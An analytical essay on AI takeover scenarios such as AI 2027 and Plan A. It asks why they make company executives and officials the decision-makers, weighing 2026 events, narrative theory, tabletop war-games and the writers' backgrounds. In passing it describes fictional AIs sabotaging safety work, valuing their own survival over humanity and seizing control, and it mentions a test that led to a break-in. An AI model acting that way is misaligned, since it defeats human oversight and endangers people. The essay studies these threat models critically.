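The scenarios depict decisions like these. The management of one company saw evidence of misbehaviour that was alarming but open to interpretation, and chose whether to go on. No law required OpenAI to stop, and voters had no say. The scenarios' critics should concede that this plot device is realistic. Unlike OpenBrain in the race ending, however, OpenAI chose to stop, and did so more than once.

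Government officials also made some of the decisions about advanced AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the two months before the end of July, officials restricted frontier models and released them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found capabilities similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. So *AI 2027* had good grounds for treating the executive branch as able to stop a company. The fact that two companies reached similar worrying capabilities within weeks also shows how close they were to each other.

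On 29 September, President Trump signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This looks much like the scenario writers' Oversight Committee, but the fictional committee can vote to shut a system down, while the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large part of the computing hardware, did not sign.

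More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a public letter in July asking for government help in building the means to slow down. State legislators have proposed compulsory outside audits, and a New York Assembly member accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat these proposals. So far these people have mostly pressed, in the sense defined in the last section, and haven't reversed a release or a pause.

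### Control without much freedom to use it

Discretion is the range of choices a decision-maker can make without somebody stopping, replacing or overtaking them. A person nobody can dismiss may therefore still have few options. Zuckerberg and Musk face little risk of being replaced, and officials only sometimes stop a release. Executives talk most about the third constraint, competitors overtaking them.

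Anthropic's pledge to pause is a good test of whether a few people control these decisions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's leaders had full formal control over the policy, but they changed it because they thought pausing alone would not achieve its purpose.

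A company that pauses alone can delay the field by roughly the length of its lead at most. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead and stops for a year. If its competitors carry on at the same speed, one of them reaches the same point two months after the leader would have. OpenBrain's lead is two months when the committee votes, and only about one month in the story of competing AIs. The delay would be longer if other companies also paused, or if they had depended on copying the leader's work, so the decision could matter more than the lead alone implies.

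Many people inside the companies have reached the same conclusion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers who see a race they can't safely slow on their own. Days after OpenAI released its most powerful public model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. The experts Nolan cites say that no single company can credibly slow down, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals.

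Executives probably have more discretion than they claim, at least over short and partial pauses. The pauses of August and September show that a company can stop much of its work for weeks without collapsing. It is also convenient for a company making a great deal of money to believe that it would stop if only the others did. Alex Bores, the Assembly member, pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. But executives cannot make a pause change the outcome for everybody else.

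Governments face the same problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that he has more room to act than that. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to internal messages, code and records of how the companies use their chips, so that each country could check that the other was keeping its word. If this would work, the obstacle is the two governments' political will, and *Plan A* is right to make them the decision-makers. But Choussat and Khoja expect that will to come from shocks such as mass unemployment, and in that case the public would matter a great deal.

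Company leaders have much more power to cause a disaster than to prevent one. A single company's test led to the Hugging Face break-in, and the company didn't need anyone else's agreement to run it. If the scenario writers are right that one badly misaligned system could take over, the leaders of any one of the five developers could cause a takeover through carelessness. Preventing one would take all five, and the Chinese developers as well.

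### Which part of the cast holds up

The evidence supports putting the managers of the leading AI companies and the people around the American president in the story. They made most of the decisions on record in 2026, often in private and at short notice, and other people found out afterwards. The evidence also gives some support to leaving Congress out of the final scenes, at least while events move this fast.

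The evidence about which insiders matter is patchier. Controlling founders such as Page and Brin can overrule a chief executive, even if scenarios leave them out, and the companies that own the data centres could do so by cutting off computing power. Employees have a stronger claim to be included than either group, because they overruled a board in 2023. They could plausibly do it again, for instance if management ordered them to continue with a system they considered dangerous.

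The assumption that a single company decides holds up worst. With five American developers at work, a committee that voted six to four to slow one of them down would still have to persuade the other four, and most of its members would have no say over those companies. *AI 2027* seems to account for this, because in its slowdown ending the President removes the rivals. The story of competing AIs, in which the President orders the shutdown himself, is closer to what happened in the summer of 2026, when officials held back models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

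## Does a story need protagonists and a decisive moment?

The record of 2026 supports much of the scenarios' choice of characters, but nothing in it resembles the committee's vote in *AI 2027*. OpenAI paused, restarted and paused again, and no single meeting settled anything for good. A 6–4 vote that leads either to extinction or to enormous wealth looks like something a storyteller would want, so it is a good test of the second explanation, that insiders dominate these scenarios because stories need protagonists.

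### What a plot needs

In the 1960s the French critic Roland Barthes tried to work out what all narratives have in common, using James Bond as one of his examples. When the telephone rings in Bond's office, he may or may not answer it, and the story would go differently in each case. Barthes called events like this cardinal functions. Between the ring and the answer, Bond may cross the room and put down his cigarette, which adds atmosphere but doesn't change what can happen next. An event is cardinal if removing it would change the story, however trivial the event is. The American critic Seymour Chatman made the same distinction in *Story and Discourse* (1978), calling the cardinal events kernels and the rest satellites.

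By this test, the vote on Agent-4 is a kernel. The march of ten thousand people in Washington in late 2026 is a satellite, because both endings would still follow without it. The leak to the *New York Times* is harder to classify. The White House was already worried and might have set up the committee anyway, but the vote to slow down depends partly on public pressure, and there would have been much less of that without the leak. So the leak, which came from one unnamed employee, is also a kernel.

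A choice needs an agent to make it, and Barthes doubted that a narrative could do without agents of some kind. But he and the critics around him defined an agent by its part in the plot, such as pursuing a goal or getting in the way, and thought different characters could fill the same part. An agent doesn't have to be a person. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of an AI system act as a single character, and Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this in a footnote by arguing that the copies have far fewer factions than any human organisation. The company in the scenario, OpenBrain, is fictional, which spared the writers from singling out a real one. Narrative theory therefore explains why a plot has a decision-maker, but not why the decision-maker should be a chief executive rather than a parliament, a trade union or a court.

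Plots also affect which causes a reader hears about. In *A Place for Stories* (1992), the environmental historian William Cronon compared two histories of the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms that ruined farms on the American Great Plains in the 1930s. Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster both published their histories in 1979 and agreed on most of the facts. Bonnifield told of people who held on and survived a natural disaster, while Worster told of a disaster that commercial farming had caused. Cronon argued that where a historian begins and ends a story determines which events in between seem to matter. He still thought some stories were better than others, because historians have to respect the evidence.

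*AI 2027* ends with AI systems in charge of the world, or close to it, so the events that matter are the ones that keep Agent-4 running or shut it down. A story about the same years that ended with a financial crash, in which lenders discover that half the new data centres will never pay for themselves, would need bankers and bond investors as characters and might never mention OpenBrain's safety team.

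### Why leaders and details are convincing

People put leaders at the centre of events even when nobody is telling them a story. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich called this habit "the romance of leadership" in a 1985 paper. In their experiments, participants read a short description of a company whose performance had changed by a smaller or larger amount, then rated how far its leader and other factors explained the change. The descriptions were otherwise the same, but participants gave the leader more weight when the change was large, whether the company had done very well or very badly.

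An AI takeover is about as extreme an outcome as anyone can describe. If people credit or blame leaders most when outcomes are extreme, writers and readers will find it natural to trace human extinction to somebody's decision, and a plot in which it results from many small decisions may feel unfinished. This is a guess, because the experiments were about company results. They also don't show that leaders are unimportant, only that people credit and blame them for reasons other than evidence.

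Detail has a similar effect. In a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable.

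Their test on forecasters is closer to AI scenarios. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some of the professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second possibility is only one of the ways the first could happen, but the average estimate for it was more than three times as high (0.47 percent against 0.14 percent). The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

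Scenario writers often supply reasons like this, and leaders are useful because their fears and ambitions provide a motive. "AI systems take over by 2030" could happen by many routes. "AI systems take over because a committee, afraid of China, votes to keep a suspect system running" is only one of them, so it can't be more likely, but many readers will probably find it more believable. Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer people made this kind of mistake when asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description. A reader of *AI 2027* could likewise ask how many of a hundred futures that start this way would leave the decision to a single committee.

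### How the writers drafted *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues started in the present, wrote one period at a time, and scrapped everything and started over many times. They finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

This order helps to explain the vote. A story with only one ending can reach it without a single decisive choice. But two endings that share their premises have to diverge somewhere, and the writers needed a small change that could plausibly make a big difference. A committee of ten suits this well, since two members changing their minds turns a 6–4 vote to continue into a 6–4 vote to stop. The writers could also have put the fork somewhere else. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the group was working on two more endings that would both branch off earlier.

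The vote also depends on luck. The safety team only has something to take to the committee because Agent-3 catches Agent-4 sabotaging its work. In a footnote, the writers say they find it very plausible that nobody would have caught it. In that case there would be no memo, no leak and no vote, and the same executives would lose control of their AI without making a decision that seemed important. The writers published a version with a decisive moment, though their own views allow for one without it.

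Scott Alexander's rewriting could have embellished the story. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in an engaging style, and "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Kokotajlo says that Alexander rewrote the text several times, but that the group had already decided what happens in it, based on its best guess. More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024. If the writers' account is right, Alexander made the committee's meeting more exciting to read about but didn't invent the committee. However, the writers want readers to treat the plot as a forecast.

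Alexander acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten that narrative convenience shaped parts of *Plan A*. He says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", and that the AI systems start an intelligence explosion soon after people hand over power in 2040 "just for narrative flow". He adds that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure the explosion is safe. Convenience therefore explains the date of the explosion and why one decision-maker is unusually sensible, but not why that decision-maker is a president.

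If storytelling supplied the decision-makers, they should be missing from the writers' technical work, and they mostly are. The supplements to *AI 2027* include forecasts of computing power, security and the speed of AI progress. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo for jasmi.news, pointed out that there was no comparable forecast of politics, although much of the story depends on it. He replied that the group had asked the experts who commented on the draft, including congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks, and had then made its best guess. This is weak evidence for the storytelling explanation, because a forecast of chip production would leave out presidents anyway. But the writers did research the decision-makers less thoroughly than the chips, which left more room for storytelling habits.

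Some changes to the cast plainly had other causes. Kokotajlo thinks that in an early draft, SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, became law. The governor vetoed the bill, and the published scenario has no meaningful regulation. Kokotajlo's group also held a contest for other people's scenarios, which drew about 15 entries. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world then moves to global governance. The Pope would make a good protagonist, but Kokotajlo marked the entry down as implausible.

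### What writing a story exposes

Scenario writers argue that writing a plan out as a story exposes gaps that general arguments hide, which is a good reply to the suspicion that they chose the form for its appeal. The AI Futures Project calls this practice "scenario scrutiny".

The group's best example comes from its own policy scenario. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. But they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. So, earlier in the story, they added an urgent programme to develop it. They also changed their recommendations for what governments should do now.

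The group's main test is whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Applying this test can add actors to the story. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that companies falling behind in the race would have reason to demand regulation, and OpenBrain's rivals demand it in *AI 2027*.

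But the method is better at testing what the characters do than at testing the choice of characters. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that every concrete scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide and who can override whom, and wanted writers to model that power explicitly. The group does recommend asking "what if?" questions, such as what would happen if the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, but that question still centres on the chief executive. To test the choice of characters, a writer would have to ask what would happen if a judge ordered OpenBrain to stop, or if the owner of its data centres cut off its access.

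The AI Futures Project also warns that people who write a scenario can become more confident in their views while staying confused about the parts they glossed over. The undefended claim that Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain may be one of those parts.

### A story without interruptions

Another objection comes from *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of AI takeover. The essay is the view of a single author, who shares most of the scenario writers' fears and thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". If a writer keeps choosing the most plausible next step, nothing unlikely ever happens. In real life, somebody might start a war over Taiwan, or an important chief executive might turn out to be a criminal.

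Suppose ten such disruptions are possible, each with an independent 10 percent chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance that one particular disruption happens and the other nine don't is under 4 percent. The smooth story is therefore nine times as likely as any story with just one named disruption, but it is still wrong about two times out of three. Because most disruptions slow AI progress, the essay puts the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

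Leaving out interruptions also affects the scenario's cast, because it removes some of the time that Congress and others would have needed to act. The essay also suggests that the scenario's turning points are too sharp. Its author is wary of stories in which a country suddenly "wakes up" to AI, as China does in the scenario, and expects many respectable people to dismiss the leaked memo as exaggerated.

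But the cast hardly changes. In the version the essay's author finds most plausible, reports of a Chinese lead drive the White House to start a de facto nationalisation and press the companies to work together, with loyal employees as a major obstacle. The author also finds an oversight committee plausible. This suggests that the insiders are not there merely to make the plot neat, but the evidence is limited because the author belongs to the same circle. Larsen, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, used to do research at MIRI.

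### The same form with other people in it

Other writers have used much the same form with different decision-makers. The Centre for Future Generations also wrote year-by-year storylines with several possible endings, but its decision points are for policymakers. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six uncertainties into five narratives. It deliberately left out any action by the British government so that officials could take the role of decision-makers and test their own policies against the narratives.

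Kokotajlo himself wrote a year-by-year story without a decisive vote. *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) describes developments such as companies training chatbots to give approved answers about their feelings. It stops in 2026, before anyone wins or loses control of the world. He seems to have needed a decisive moment only when he wrote a story that reached an outcome.

Storytelling therefore explains quite well why the future of humanity in *AI 2027* depends on one moment with two possible results. It may also explain part of the preference for small groups, since a writer can describe ten people changing their minds in a sentence but needs much longer to do the same for 150 million voters. It doesn't explain well why the ten are executives and officials. An election would suit a story just as well, because it has a fixed date, an uncertain result and a clear winner. *AI 2027* even contains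 one, in November 2028, but the writers put the decisive vote thirteen months earlier because they expected the technology to arrive before the election.

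## Do the role-playing exercises behind the scenarios choose the cast?

*AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. In a tabletop exercise, each player makes decisions for one actor in an unfolding crisis while a facilitator runs the game. Someone has to choose those actors before play begins, so the exercises may have determined the scenario's decision-makers before anyone worked out its plot.

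### How a session runs

In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Steven Adler described one of the group's sessions in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Two played the American President and his chief of staff, one man played the entire AI safety movement, and Adler played the AI. Every character had some influence over AI, and the players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security to decide what their characters would do.

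The scenario in the AI Futures Project's game begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it. Adler first rolled dice to set the AI's values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity.

Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. The players negotiate and say what their characters do, and the game master rules on the results. If the player for China orders a cyberattack, for example, the game master decides whether it works. The game master has to rule quickly, and one person who has played both this game and a shorter one complained that the response to a creative plan depended on what the game master had time to work out.

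A session needs 8 to 14 players and takes four hours, enough for at most eight rounds. Most sessions end with superintelligence, but they differ in almost every other way. In some, the governments do nothing and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI is sometimes misaligned and sometimes does what people want. Cyberattacks always happen, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated to a third world war. The ending is open, but the list of players limits who can bring it about.

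### Who has a seat, and who doesn't

Adler mentions the President, the chief of staff, the safety movement and the AI. Another player, who took part in two later variants, also lists China, Europe and the leading AI companies. Nobody in either account plays Congress, a court, the voters, a trade union, the companies that own the data centres, or India.

Giving an actor a seat in the exercise tends to make it a decision-maker, because its player spends every round thinking about what to do next. Actors without a seat become part of the background that the game master describes between rounds. Suppose the player for the leading company decides to keep using a suspicious system. Someone playing Congress might threaten to cut off the company's government contracts, offer the President support in return for a shutdown, or call the chief executive to testify. If no one is playing Congress, the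 game master may mention that it is holding hearings, but the other players will carry on, because a hearing that no player is running can't surprise them.

*AI 2027* closely resembles the result of such a game. Its executives, officials and AI systems make plans, while Congress, the public and most foreign governments appear through subpoenas, opinion polls and summits. But the exercises didn't necessarily cause this, because the designers presumably gave seats to the actors they already thought were powerful, and that belief could explain both the game and the scenario. The greater danger is that the game seems to confirm the belief. After a dozen sessions in which presidents and executives decided everything, a designer could easily mistake his own choice of players for evidence about who holds power.

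The starting date also limits who can affect the outcome. The AI Futures Project starts its exercise in April 2027, which it considers the last point in its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, and expected governments to consider extreme measures afterwards. Any law that a legislature might have passed in 2025 or 2026 is therefore settled before the first round. In the summer of 2026, American officials restricted two companies' models. This was arguably an early major intervention, so the assumption already looks weaker than it did when the group designed the game.

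The AI's seat has a similar effect. One commenter on the later sessions thought that one to four AI characters was too few. They expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, since copies of the same model pursue different goals when different people instruct them. Someone familiar with the game replied that a few characters were a fair approximation, because the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90 percent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. That may be right, but only if each company's AIs all work towards the same goals.

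### Intelligence Rising, where dice stand in for Congress

The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed separately from *AI 2027*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Intelligence Rising has four teams: two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

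In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides up its AI research effort. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and the facilitator then works out the results. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed. Nobody plays the AI. When a team builds the most advanced kind of system, the players roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

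Under the rules of Intelligence Rising, dice rolls, score comparisons and sudden shocks represent actors without a team. A dice roll decides the American election every second turn, or every four years of game time, after the facilitator has allowed for factors such as unemployment or foreign interference. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or compare soft power scores to represent the company's lawsuit. Start-ups appear only as sudden shocks. Congress, the courts and the voters can therefore block a move or change the government, but they can't make moves of their own or negotiate.

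Several findings resemble the plot of *AI 2027*. Companies nearly always raced when their research was public, and they told governments that safety was important while often neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models several times in 2026, but those pauses set it back by weeks, while a team that delayed in the last turn of a game would have given up its chance to win.

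The rules produced some of this. The designers gave the teams formal victory conditions and set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments are slow and reactive, they are partly describing their own design. They acknowledge this, and warn that the facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper, push its stories in particular directions. The findings also rest mostly on three facilitators' memories, because they filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

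But one footnote in the paper describes something close to a test of which teams the game needs. In early games, before there were fixed rules, the designers tried adding other teams. They found that actors who neither did advanced AI research nor had the authority to govern it directly could do very little and tended not to change the outcome much. The designers think this reflects a real imbalance of power. If they are right, leaving such actors out saves time without losing much.

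This evidence supports the view that a few insiders matter most, but it's thin. The footnote doesn't give the number of games or list the extra teams. The evidence also doesn't clearly apply to Congress, which can pass laws governing AI research, even if it rarely does so quickly. The designers gave Microsoft a team, partly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but they didn't give OpenAI one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups went on to lead the field and that the game could hardly have modelled Sam Altman's growing role.

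### A cabinet meeting and a team called "The Public"

RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the government, has its players represent a different group. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a meeting of cabinet-level officials. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the committee.

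The exercise takes two hours and has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The players discuss what to recommend to the President. The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories, and they have to advise him again.

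No player in this exercise represented a company, or even the President. The players spent much of their time trying to work out who was responsible, because a Chinese attack seemed to call for military preparations and a rogue AI for rapid cooperation with China. Their discussions also kept returning to people outside the room. They couldn't shut down dangerous machines without the companies that made and operated them, and they noted that most people with AI expertise worked in the private sector. In two of the four runs they discussed the public, first as people who might panic and later as people who might try to protect themselves. Smith and colleagues say officials need to better understand the public's reactions, which treats the public as something else for the committee to monitor.

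*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on a different scenario, found that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Such a response is easier to recommend when nobody in the room has the job of defending those procedures.

RAND chose the roles in its exercise to suit its question of how the American government should prepare for a crisis. The exercise shows that the cast changes when the organisers' question does. A reader who knew only RAND's exercises would think that cabinet members decide the future of AI, while one who knew only *AI 2027* would add company executives.

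The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, tried to include nearly everybody. At a test in Berkeley, about 40 people played three rounds in teams that included OpenAI, Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, the AI, investors under the name "Capital", and "The Public". The three people playing The Public spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then tried to launch some kind of coup against the American government, which was still unresolved when the game ended. An earlier version also had a European Union team, but its players found little to do, and Phoenix dropped it.

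So giving an actor a seat in the game isn't enough to make it a decision-maker. The Public had players but no clear powers, such as voting in an election or calling a strike, and a coup was the most dramatic option left. The European players may have had little to do because Europe really has little influence over AI, or because the game had no rules for what Europe does well, such as regulating access to a large market. A game can't show which is true unless its designers first work out what each actor can do.

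### Two sessions with opposite endings

The player who took part in the two variants could compare them more directly. The first had a story similar to *Plan A*, with an unusually competent and worried American government leading the way to a pause. In the second, the competent and worried government was China's, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their characters to act in real life. Humans won the first session easily, and the AIs won the second easily.

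The player's explanation was bargaining power. When America proposes a deal, China has good reason to accept because, as *Plan A* also argues, it is losing the race. When China proposes the deal, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't take the risk seriously. In the second session, China couldn't even persuade partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

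This argument is plausible, but the two results are weak evidence for it. If the change of government made no difference and humans won half of all sessions, a win followed by a loss would still happen 25 percent of the time. The sessions also differed in other ways. The AI's goals are drawn at random each time, and in the second session the AI badly wanted power, within some ethical limits. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

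Even if the pattern is real, it concerns only which of the governments that already had seats is competent, so it can't show whether a competent Congress or a well-organised public would also have changed the ending.

### Playing the same story with different seats

To test whether the roles in an exercise determine who makes the decisions in the resulting scenario, organisers would have to change only the roles and keep the starting scenario, rules and starting date the same. Half the sessions could use the usual roles. The other half could add, say, a congressional leader, a federal judge and the head of a company that owns data centres, each with written rules about what they can do and how long it takes. For example, passing a law might take two rounds and getting an emergency court order might take one.

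If the new seats raised the human win rate from 50 to 80 percent, organisers would need about 40 sessions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. When *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project had run a little over 30 sessions in total.

Smaller tests could also help. Observers could count how often a move by one of the added players changed what an executive or president did, which doesn't depend on how the game ends. Organisers could give ten game masters the same move, such as a judge ordering the leading company to stop training, and ask each separately whether the company obeys. If their rulings differed widely, the background in these games would depend more on the game master than on the rules.

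The roles in these exercises are easy to change. Organisers in the animal welfare movement ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged, then adapted it to plan for their movement rather than to test the original game. Their version kept the governments and AI companies but added meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. Adding Congress and the courts in the same way would show whether those institutions really are too slow to matter, as *AI 2027* assumes, or only seem so when nobody is playing them.

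## Do the writers describe the world they come from?

The designers of the tabletop exercises gave seats to the actors they already thought were powerful, a view they may have formed during their own careers. Someone who has spent years around AI companies might find it natural to put those companies at the centre of the future. If this is the main reason scenarios centre insiders, a writer's career should predict who makes the decisions in their scenario.

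### Where the writers worked

According to the AI Futures Project's biographies, only one of the four people who wrote the content of *AI 2027* had worked at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI who worked on scenario planning, and he called for more transparency from the top AI companies when he left. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative and previously worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety. Romeo Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard and had held a fellowship at a policy institute. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the exercises, also helps manage an AI venture fund with a philanthropic arm.

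Most of the writers count as insiders through the policy circle around the companies rather than the companies themselves. The same is true of many of the people who commented on drafts. About 80 commenters agreed to be named. At least five of them had worked at OpenAI, including Adler and Miles Brundage, and Helen Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The list also includes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the industry's claims, but few, if any, judges, trade unionists or elected politicians, though the tabletop exercises included some congressional staffers.

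Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and by the time he published *Situational Awareness* that June he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The firm gives him a financial reason to want people to believe in rapid progress, though he may equally have founded the firm because he already expected it.

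Neither Aschenbrenner's career nor his investment firm explains his choice of decision-makers very well. If writers put the decisions where they used to work, he should have left them with the AI companies, but he expected the government to take over. An AI investor can profit from a boom whoever is in charge, and a government takeover could cost the companies' shareholders a lot of money.

### What a position lets someone see

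Feminist philosophers of science developed the best-known account of how social position affects what people know. In "Situated Knowledges" (1988), Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and she mocked the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere as a "god trick". Sandra Harding, a leading proponent of standpoint theory, argued that researchers should start from the lives of people with little power, because those people often notice assumptions that the powerful have never had to question. Haraway warned that the views of the less powerful need criticism too.

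Standpoint theory implies that a former governance researcher at OpenAI probably knows how a safety memo travels through a company and which excuses executives make for ignoring it. He is less likely to know how quickly a judge can issue an emergency order, or what a union can do when its members' jobs disappear. So readers have more reason to trust *AI 2027* about the argument inside OpenBrain than about what Congress and the courts could do, where the writers also offer the least argument. The theory can't show that they are wrong about Congress, but it is a reason to check what they say about it first.

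### An OpenAI story by someone who left OpenAI

In August 2025 the critic SE Gyges argued that *AI 2027* is in effect OpenAI's pitch to investors. Gyges doesn't think anybody paid the writers, and considers Kokotajlo sincere. Gyges argues instead that a company that needs to raise billions of dollars will look much harder for reasons to think its technology will be worth trillions than for reasons to doubt it. Its employees hear the favourable arguments for years, and one who leaves in protest over safety can still hold most of the company's assumptions.

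As evidence, Gyges lists uncertain questions that *AI 2027* settles in the way OpenAI would prefer. In the scenario, progress on benchmarks keeps leading to progress in real research, and computing power determines who wins. One American company is well ahead of the others, and the race that matters is against China, which gives the government a reason to fund the company and not to regulate it. Gyges accepts that any of these could be true, but doubts that the writers chose all of them by chance.

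In the story, an AI that can do most office jobs goes on sale in July 2027, and the writers mention new apps, better video games and a boom in start-ups. Gyges thinks that losing most white-collar work would end the world as we know it, and that the writers barely consider this because they know few people outside technology. Gyges also thinks the story's remedies are too small. OpenBrain's leaders are supposed to listen a little more to the safety team and be supervised by a committee. Gyges would have considered more drastic options, such as taking the technology away from profit-making companies, having an international consortium develop it, or setting strict criteria for stopping.

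These omissions affect which characters appear. OpenBrain's managers can heed a memo, but only legislatures and governments can take a technology out of private hands or set up an international consortium. A writer who considers only remedies that a company could adopt needs few characters from outside the company.

Events in 2026 support Gyges on one important point, since no American company had a lead like OpenBrain's. But the argument has problems. In one of the two endings, the company's product kills nearly everyone, which would be a strange thing to tell investors. *Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's group published about a year after the critique, relies on an international agreement, which Gyges had listed among the serious options. Gyges also concedes that the criticism would be much the same if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI, because more people outside the company than inside it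 probably believe its version of events. If that is right, the argument depends on opinion across the whole industry, and knowing where the writers used to work can neither confirm nor refute it.

### The replies to Gyges

One commenter who knew Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI called the accusation of bias ridiculous, pointing out that most of the main writers had never worked at an AI company and that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before he was hired. When he left, he was willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. Gyges answered that people who resign loudly usually have a quarrel with their employer, so their next story will probably be about that employer.

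That answer makes the theory hard to test. If staying at OpenAI and leaving in protest both show the company's influence, nothing in Kokotajlo's career could count as evidence against the theory. Comparing what he wrote before and after working there would be more informative. By Gyges's account he joined in 2022, the year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. The Centre for Future Generations, which used that story in its own research, describes it as a single timeline that follows computing power, algorithmic breakthroughs and the incentives of institutions. No group of executives settles anything in that story, but one does in *AI 2027*, which he wrote after leaving. The change is in the direction Gyges would predict, but Kokotajlo also had less need for a decisive moment in the earlier story, because it never reaches an outcome.

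Other replies disputed how Gyges had read the text. *AI 2027* says that AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would be without them. Gyges took this to mean 50 percent faster than competitors, and later admitted the mistake but still expected much smaller gains. A commenter on *agi probably not 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the critique, objected that Gyges treats OpenBrain as an alias for OpenAI. Elsewhere, Gyges argued that OpenBrain sells its greatly improved model to the public, but that Google, for example, would be more likely to keep such a model for its own use.

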